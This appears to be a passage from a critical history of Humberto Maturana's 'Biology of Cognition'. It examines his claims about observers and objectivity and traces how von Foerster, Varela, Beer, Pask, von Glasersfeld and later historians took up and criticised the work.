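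Maturana argued that self-consciousness exists in language, which takes at least two organisms, and not in the brain. He thought that nobody could explain self-consciousness in terms of excitation, inhibition or networks. But he did not make thinking depend on language, and he cited studies of people with split brains, in whom the half that cannot speak can still do what an observer would call abstract thinking.

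Maturana's derivation of the observer has a gap because it assumes a nervous system that can treat its own states as separate things. In part V, he listed how it does this among the questions still to answer, yet he wrote in his conclusions that he had "shown the emergence of the observer". He had shown only that an observer could emerge from orienting behavior if the nervous system had that ability.

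### No object of knowledge

Part III of "Biology of Cognition" opens with the sentence "Anything said is said by an observer." This is close to a truism on its own, but Maturana used it to separate terms that describe how an organism operates from terms that describe relations visible only to someone who can see the organism and its surroundings together. He assigned purpose, meaning, information, and memory as stored pictures to the observer. He included even time, because a nervous system always works in the present. The distinction is useful because a biologist who writes that a frog "recognizes" a fly may be describing either the frog's nerves or the fit between frog and fly, and should know which.

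Maturana then applied the distinction to observers. They are living systems too, and to describe something is to interact with it. A description therefore represents only relations that arise in interactions, and nobody can describe anything as it is apart from those interactions. He accepted that interactions need a substratum in which to take place, but held that observers cannot characterize it. He concluded that "there is no object of knowledge." He saw knowledge as the ability to act adequately in a situation, alone or with others.

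Maturana denied that his position was solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Citing Wittgenstein, he said that we must be silent about what lies beyond description, but he did not claim that nothing does. In 1978 he added that an observer cannot exist alone, since observers arise in language, which requires more than one organism. This supports his denial only if the second organism exists beyond the first one's descriptions, and Maturana's position gave him no way to say that it does.

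### The charge of circularity

Maturana uses facts about nerve cells to argue that facts are observers' descriptions. If he is right, the facts about nerve cells are descriptions too, and it is unclear why they should persuade anyone who describes things differently. Robert Cohen and Marx Wartofsky raised a related problem in their editorial preface to Maturana and Varela's 1980 book. They admired the work but noted that describing living systems from outside "already seems to violate" the requirement that such systems refer only to themselves.

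Maturana knew his argument was circular and treated the circularity as part of the theory. In 1970 he wrote that whatever he said drew its validity from the whole theory, "which, I assert, explains why I can say it." In his 1978 paper "Cognition" he raised the objection more bluntly, that he had denied objectivity by assuming it. He answered that he had defined a network of relations that, *if* it existed objectively, would produce an observer whose descriptions had no objective content.

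Some circles of this kind are harmless. People use their eyes to study eyes, and a theory of vision should explain how its author could have seen the evidence. But a false theory can also explain how its author came to state it. The claim that every statement is made up in a dream would do so. Maturana's answer therefore shows at most that his theory is consistent. Anyone who asks whether it is true will want evidence, such as the kittens, which Maturana presented in the ordinary way.

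The conditional answer also has a price. Let *R* be the claim that nervous systems are objectively as Maturana describes them, and *K* the claim that somebody can know this objectively. He argues that

*R* → not *K*.

*R* could be true without anyone knowing it, so this is not a contradiction. But a person who accepts the argument can no longer claim to know *R*.

### The realist's reply

A critic of Maturana can accept his biology. The systems theorist John Mingers, in *The Contribution of Systemic Thought to Critical Realism*, counts autopoiesis among the central concepts of critical realism. Critical realists, following the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, hold that the world exists independently of what anyone knows about it, while knowledge of it is a fallible human product. They can agree that every description comes from an observer with a particular kind of body without agreeing that the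 thing described also depends on the observer. Bhaskar used the term "epistemic fallacy" for reducing questions about what exists to questions about what people can know.

One of Maturana's comparisons helps the realist. In *Biology of Language* he likened people to a pharmacologist who identifies a hormone by the changes it causes in a female rabbit. He thought our descriptions resemble an independent reality no more than these changes resemble the hormone. But the pharmacologist still learns about the hormone. If one substance changes the rabbit and another does not, the substances differed before anyone injected them.

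If Maturana replied that "substance" and "rabbit" belong to yet another description, the same would be true of every word in his own theory, so the reply would not count against the realist in particular. In "Cognition" he also conceded more than he needed to by allowing one claim about the substratum, that its relational structure must be "in some way, isomorphic" with that of our descriptions. This means that the relations in one correspond to relations in the other. A realist who thinks that science discovers the structure of the world, if not its inner nature, could accept that.

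### Values and truth

In a postscript on ethics, Maturana extended the argument to values. He held that all reasoning starts from premises that people accept without proof, and that any final frame of reference is relative, so "no absolute system of values is possible." He drew the same conclusion about truth and falsehood "in the cultural domain." In his view, people must therefore choose their values openly instead of attributing them to God or reason. They can win others over by "aesthetic seduction," but not by argument alone.

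This does not quite follow. Cruelty may be wrong even if people lack a shared starting point for proving it. The claim about truth also faces a familiar objection. If the claim is itself relative, a reader with another frame of reference may ignore it, and if it is not, then not all such truths are relative. Maturana could exempt biology by placing it outside culture, but "Cognition" lists science, along with political doctrines and religions, as a cultural system with its own internal standards.

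Maturana did keep one fixed standard, writing in 1970 that the only final test of valid behavior is whether it maintains one's living organization, directly or indirectly. This rules out the belief that people can live without food, but it rules out much less in ethics, because a cruel society can keep its members alive.

"Cognition" also gives an example of error in which a teacher asks a student to measure a tower's height with an altimeter. The student uses the altimeter's length to find the height by geometric triangulation, and fails the physics test. Maturana held that this is a mistake only in the domain that the teacher had in mind. This is fair to the student only because the geometry gave the right height, since a student who reported half that height would be wrong in both domains.

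### Objectivity in parentheses

Maturana restated his position in "Ontology of Observing", a paper in the 1988 workbook of the American Society for Cybernetics. He now distinguished two ways of explaining things. People who use "objectivity without parentheses" assume that things exist independently of them, so whoever has access to reality is right and can demand obedience. People who put objectivity in parentheses accept that observers bring things into existence by distinguishing them. For them, many domains of reality exist, all equally valid "if not equally pleasant", and people settle serious disagreements by creating a common domain together.

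This has some appeal as a warning against using "reality" to silence opponents, but as a theory of existence it goes well beyond the report. In 1970 Maturana asked that nothing be said about the substratum, but he now wrote that "nothing exists in the substratum" and that without observers nothing exists. In the same workbook Ernst von Glasersfeld defended constructivism, the view that people build their knowledge instead of receiving it, against the charge of solipsism. He wrote that constructivists do not deny that there is a reality, only that anyone can know it. That defense fits Maturana's report better than his restatement.

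Maturana also explained why people cannot walk through walls. Living systems and walls both exist in the domain of things made of molecules, and observers distinguish a wall as something that molecular entities like themselves cannot pass through. But people still walk into glass doors they have not noticed.

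## How second-order cybernetics received the report

"Biology of Cognition" claims that living is a process of cognition and that anything said is said by an observer. A reader can accept either claim without the other. The cyberneticians around Maturana mostly took up the claim about the observer, which became a motto of second-order cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication that includes the observer in its subject matter.

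Von Foerster defined first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observing systems. An engineer who works out how a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C is doing first-order cybernetics. A second-order cybernetician also asks about the engineer, who chose to treat the heater and the room as one system and 20 °C as its goal.

Others had raised similar questions before the report. In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead urged the American Society for Cybernetics to apply cybernetics to its own practice. In 1969 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished observers who state a system's purpose from observers who state their own. Maturana added a biological account of what an observer is. Von Foerster was learning from him directly, and his paper for the Chicago symposium, *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition*, opens by thanking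 Maturana, Günther and Ashby for trying to enlighten him on "life, logic, and large systems".

### A circle of propositions

Von Foerster wrote "Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things" in 1972 as the laboratory's Report 9.3, and it also appears in his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He argued that physicists had learned from relativity and quantum theory that a description implies a describer, so science now needed a theory of the describer. Because only living things can observe, he thought biologists must write this theory and also account for their own writing of it.

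His main propositions, in order, come to this:

- People experience the environment as a place where objects rest, move or change.
- Sameness and change belong to representations. When a cube turns, somebody has to compare two views and judge that they show one cube.
- Objects and events are not primary experiences. They represent relations.
- A living organism computes the relations that maintain its own integrity.
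- A theory of communication must not assume messages or symbols at the start, since it is meant to explain them.
- An organism's descriptions show in its movements. Approach and withdrawal come before "yes" and "no".
- The information in a description depends on what an observer can infer from it.
- The environment contains no information. It is as it is.

Von Foerster then sends the reader back to the first proposition, forming a circle. Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, says the circle begins with Maturana's sentence about the observer, but it begins with objects.

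Several of von Foerster's propositions match the report closely. Like him, Maturana held that information exists only for an observer and that communication does not transfer messages. Von Foerster's organism, which computes what maintains its integrity, is a version of Maturana's circular organization, and both men deliberately made their theories circular. But von Foerster kept the terms "representation" and "computation", which Maturana distrusted, and made them safe to use by letting representations stand for relations instead of things. His proposition about the organism's integrity is the closest he came to the thesis that living is cognition. He used it as one step in a circle of propositions and did not argue for it separately.

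### Maturana's theorem and von Foerster's corollary

In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) gave the name "Humberto Maturana's Theorem Number One" to the sentence "Anything said is said by an observer". The chapter comes from a speech he gave in 1974 at the dinner of a conference that Klaus Krippendorff organized in Philadelphia, as Krippendorff recalls in the *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023), by Krippendorff and Pooley. The conference's official tape covered only the discussions, so the printed chapter is probably not a transcript. Von Foerster's archive in Vienna holds a ten-page draft of the chapter dated 12 May 1975, and the printed version cites an article from 1975.

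He added a corollary to the theorem, "Anything said is said *to* an observer." He used the two statements to derive a connection between observers, language and society. Language connects observers, and two observers with a language form the smallest possible society. He compared the three to the chicken, the egg and the rooster, since nobody can say which came first and each needs the others.

Krippendorff thought the corollary was an important shift because it made language social. But in the report, in the sentence right after the "theorem", Maturana already has the observer speaking to another observer, "who could be himself". Von Foerster left out that exception. A person talking to himself is speaking to an observer, but he does not make a society. That requires a second person, which neither the theorem nor the corollary guarantees. Maturana argued for it separately, in his account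 of how language grows out of orienting behavior.

Von Foerster next attacked objectivity, which he defined as the rule that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He called this nonsense, because an observer without properties could not describe anything. But the rule only restricts what the description contains, so it allows the observer to have the properties needed to produce one. A nurse needs eyes to read a thermometer, but she can record "38.5 °C" without describing her eyes.

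Von Foerster's example was that if Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and little about the painting. That is a fair point about obscenity, but if Mr. X says the painting is two meters wide, we learn something about the painting. At a later symposium, also in *Understanding Understanding*, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram asked why his experiments surprised him if people invent their own reality. Von Foerster replied that Pribram invented his surprises too, and that he was surprised because he had stopped insisting on explanations. This doesn't explain why one result surprised Pribram and another did not.

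Von Foerster ended the speech with ethics. Borrowing Pask's distinction, he argued that social cybernetics must let observers state their own purposes. Otherwise, other people will do it for them, and the observers will be able to say that they only obeyed orders. This is a decent moral appeal, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that everything said is said by an observer, because a clerk who obeys orders is also an observer.

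Von Foerster also did not mention Mead, which disappointed Krippendorff, who had heard her speak in 1967. Years later, von Foerster quoted that speech in his lecture "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics", but for her description of cybernetics as a language that people from many disciplines could share. He also traced the turn toward the observer to advances in neurophysiology and neuropsychiatry. He said that writing a theory of the brain requires a brain, so a complete theory has to account for its own writing.

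### Varela's formalism

Francisco Varela, a former student of Maturana's, accepted the biology but wanted it to be more exact. In the introduction to their 1980 book, Maturana recalled Varela saying that if a circular organization was enough to characterize a living system, it should be possible to describe that organization more formally. Maturana replied that a complete description in words had to come first. The description they wrote became the 1972 essay on autopoiesis.

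Von Foerster helped the idea reach English readers. According to Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture*, he arranged for the journal *BioSystems* to publish an article, which appeared in 1974 with Varela as first author. The article included a computer model in which particles on a grid link into a closed chain around a catalyst, and new links replace those that decay.

Varela also supplied one of the two calculi that von Foerster called the pillars of a theory of the observer. Self-reference causes trouble in ordinary logic because a statement such as "this sentence is false" amounts to

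*x* = not *x*,

and neither "true" nor "false" solves it. In 1975 Varela introduced a third value that negation leaves unchanged, so the equation has a solution. This makes it possible to reason about self-reference without contradiction. It does not explain how a nervous system comes to treat its own states as separate things, which was the missing step in Maturana's derivation of the observer.

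The other calculus deals with operations that work on their own results. Von Foerster gave the example "This sentence has … letters." Writing in "thirty-one" or "thirty-three" makes it true, but most other numbers fail. Repeating an operation can also lead to such a stable value. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 gives results that approach 2 from any starting point. Von Foerster thought that objects were stable values of this kind, which an organism reaches by repeatedly acting and sensing.

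This is an elegant way to describe perception in a closed nervous system, and it also shows the limits of closure. Suppose the organism halves its present value and adds *e*, an amount that depends on its surroundings. The value settles where

*x* = *x*/2 + *e*, that is, *x* = 2*e*.

The loop still produces the value itself, but the value now tracks something outside it.

Varela moved away from Maturana on two points in his 1979 book, *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. He reserved "autopoiesis" for systems that literally produce their components, such as cells, and used a broader notion of closure for nervous systems and societies. He also accepted informational explanations again, as a complement to mechanistic ones. He kept the connection between life and cognition, and built much of his later work on it.

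### Beer's living institutions

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, wrote the preface to the essay on autopoiesis. He was then known in Chile for SYNCO, the Allende government's project to manage the economy with cybernetics. Maturana and von Foerster taught cybernetics to the project's engineers and administrators, as Letelier recounts in *Cybernetics in Chile*.

Beer was enthusiastic but thought the two biologists had stopped too soon. An institution keeps its identity while its staff and business change, so he held that institutions can be autopoietic and that, by the essay's own reasoning, they are then alive. But a hospital does not produce its nurses, so Beer's claim works only if a hospital's components are things like roles and decisions, which it does produce. Maturana himself had allowed for this kind of extension when he listed nations among self-referring systems. Beer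 was interested in what makes an institution alive and able to survive, and he made much less of the idea that it might therefore know things.

### Pask's conversations

Pask met Maturana in London in the early 1970s, at a meeting in a hotel suite that its organizer called the First International Conference on Self-Referential Systems. Bernard Scott, who worked for Pask and was there, recalls five participants. They agreed that organisms and people in conversation are both closed systems, but in different senses. An observer infers an organism's closure from its behavior, but can take part in conversation with a person and say "you" and "I".

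Pask was then developing conversation theory, which deals with how people learn and come to share concepts. His team drew maps showing how a learner can build one topic from others. Günther asked where the analysis would end if they kept dividing topics into their parts. He was delighted when Pask's colleague Dionysius Kallikourdis answered that it would go in a circle, because concepts form closed networks.

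Pask described a structure that resembles Maturana's circular organization but is made of concepts instead of molecules. He also separated the psychological individual from the body that carries it, so that one person arguing with himself could count as two participants. In his theory, the unit that knows need not be an organism, so he did not need the thesis that living is cognition.

### What von Glasersfeld found missing

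Ernst von Glasersfeld reached a similar view of knowledge through philosophy and psychology. He names Vico, Berkeley, Kant and above all Piaget, who studied how children build up their ideas of objects. In *Distinguishing the Observer* (1990), von Glasersfeld agrees with Maturana that people make their concepts out of their own experience and cannot compare them with a world beyond it. In place of Maturana's "effective operation", von Glasersfeld uses "viability", meaning that an idea works in the experience of the person who holds it.

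Von Glasersfeld had more trouble with Maturana's account of how the observer arises, and says he took over a decade to find an interpretation of it. On his reading, observers arise by distinguishing themselves, much as Descartes found himself doubting. But a person who finds himself immersed in language must already be able to find himself. Von Glasersfeld calls that ability consciousness and writes that Maturana "says nothing" about its origin.

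Memory is a related problem. Maturana rejected the idea of memory as stored pictures and described remembering as reliving an experience. Von Glasersfeld argues that to know one is *re*living an experience, one has to step out of the stream of experience for a moment and recognize that one has had it before. That takes reflection, and he finds no account of it in Maturana. He assumes that observers generate the ability to reflect by distinguishing themselves as reflecting, which comes close to assuming what he wanted explained.

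Von Glasersfeld is more protective of Maturana when others object. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth had charged Maturana with circularity, and von Glasersfeld answers that a circle has no beginning and that Maturana never claimed a foundation outside experience. But he admits that coherence is not enough, since Leibniz's theory of monads was coherent too, and says Maturana's ideas should be judged by whether they remain useful.

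Von Glasersfeld, then, shared Maturana's theory of knowledge but did not need his theory of life. The American Society for Cybernetics showed the same emphasis on knowledge at a conference it held in Felton, California, in October 1988, with a full day each for Powers, von Glasersfeld and Maturana. Participants read all three papers in advance. Each day they studied one man's text in small groups and questioned him in the evening, so that they would understand him before arguing with him. Maturana's text was "Ontology of Observing", and the 1970 report was not on the program.

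### How much came from Ashby?

In *Life After Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that autopoietic theory rests on Ashby's framework and inherits its weaknesses. Ashby had described cybernetics as a study of machines regardless of what they are made of. He was also known for "ultrastability", a system's ability to change how it behaves when vital quantities, such as blood sugar, leave their safe range.

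Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reject this reading. They say it depends on a few shared words and a couple of citations, and point out that Maturana mentions ultrastability in 1970 only in connection with the nervous system. Their main argument is that a cell makes new components as old ones disappear, while Ashby's components stay the same and only change state, as when a switch goes from on to off.

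They find closer relatives in the biologists Robert Rosen and Paul Weiss, and in Piaget. Weiss, for example, proposed that a collection of parts is a system if the whole varies much less than its parts do:

*V*(whole) ≪ *V*(a) + *V*(b) + … + *V*(n).

This formula describes a cell well, since its molecules fluctuate while the cell persists. It would also describe one of Ashby's machines, in which one part compensates for another, so it does not distinguish the two traditions. Any argument for distinguishing them has to depend on production.

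On that point Bich and Arnellos are right about autopoiesis. Their case is weaker for the 1970 report, where Maturana still called the living system homeostatic and described it in causal terms. They also concede that their preferred comparisons hold even where nobody can show a direct historical link, so the comparisons show a similarity without settling whether there was any influence. Scott sees a forerunner of closure in Ashby, who in 1956 wrote of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". Maturana probably took some of his conceptual tools from Ashby and applied them to a question Ashby had not asked.

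### The historians' judgment

In *Cybernetics in Chile*, Letelier calls the report foundational and credits the friendship between Maturana and von Foerster with "a fundamental change in our understanding of Systems Science". Scott calls von Foerster's laboratory "an island of sanity". Both are sympathetic sources, since Letelier has worked on autopoiesis himself and Scott was also a participant.

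Pangaro (2003), in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, is more careful about who influenced whom. He had known von Foerster and worked with Pask, and he tried to trace von Foerster's influence on Pask and Maturana. He gave up, telling his audience in Vienna that it was impossible because the three men's thinking was too entangled. That seems right for the years at Urbana, when they were reading each other's drafts, though we can safely credit Maturana with the wording of the "theorem".

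Krippendorff, the harshest critic among those who were there, told Pooley in an interview that von Foerster "psychologized" cybernetics by putting a lone observer where Mead had put society, and that hardly anyone developed the corollary. He also called Maturana "a kind of biological determinist" who never really got into language. The complaint about the corollary is fair to von Foerster's short speech. His complaint about language is hard to accept, because much of the report is about how language arises between organisms.

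N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, wrote a more detached and more probing history in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She divides cybernetics into three periods, dominated in turn by homeostasis, reflexivity and virtuality, and puts Maturana at the center of the second. She thinks closure makes his theory strong as an account of observers, but also makes it hard for him to describe interactions that change a system instead of returning it to its circular organization. Maturana allowed for such changes in learning and evolution, but closure did not help him explain what the walking kittens had learned.
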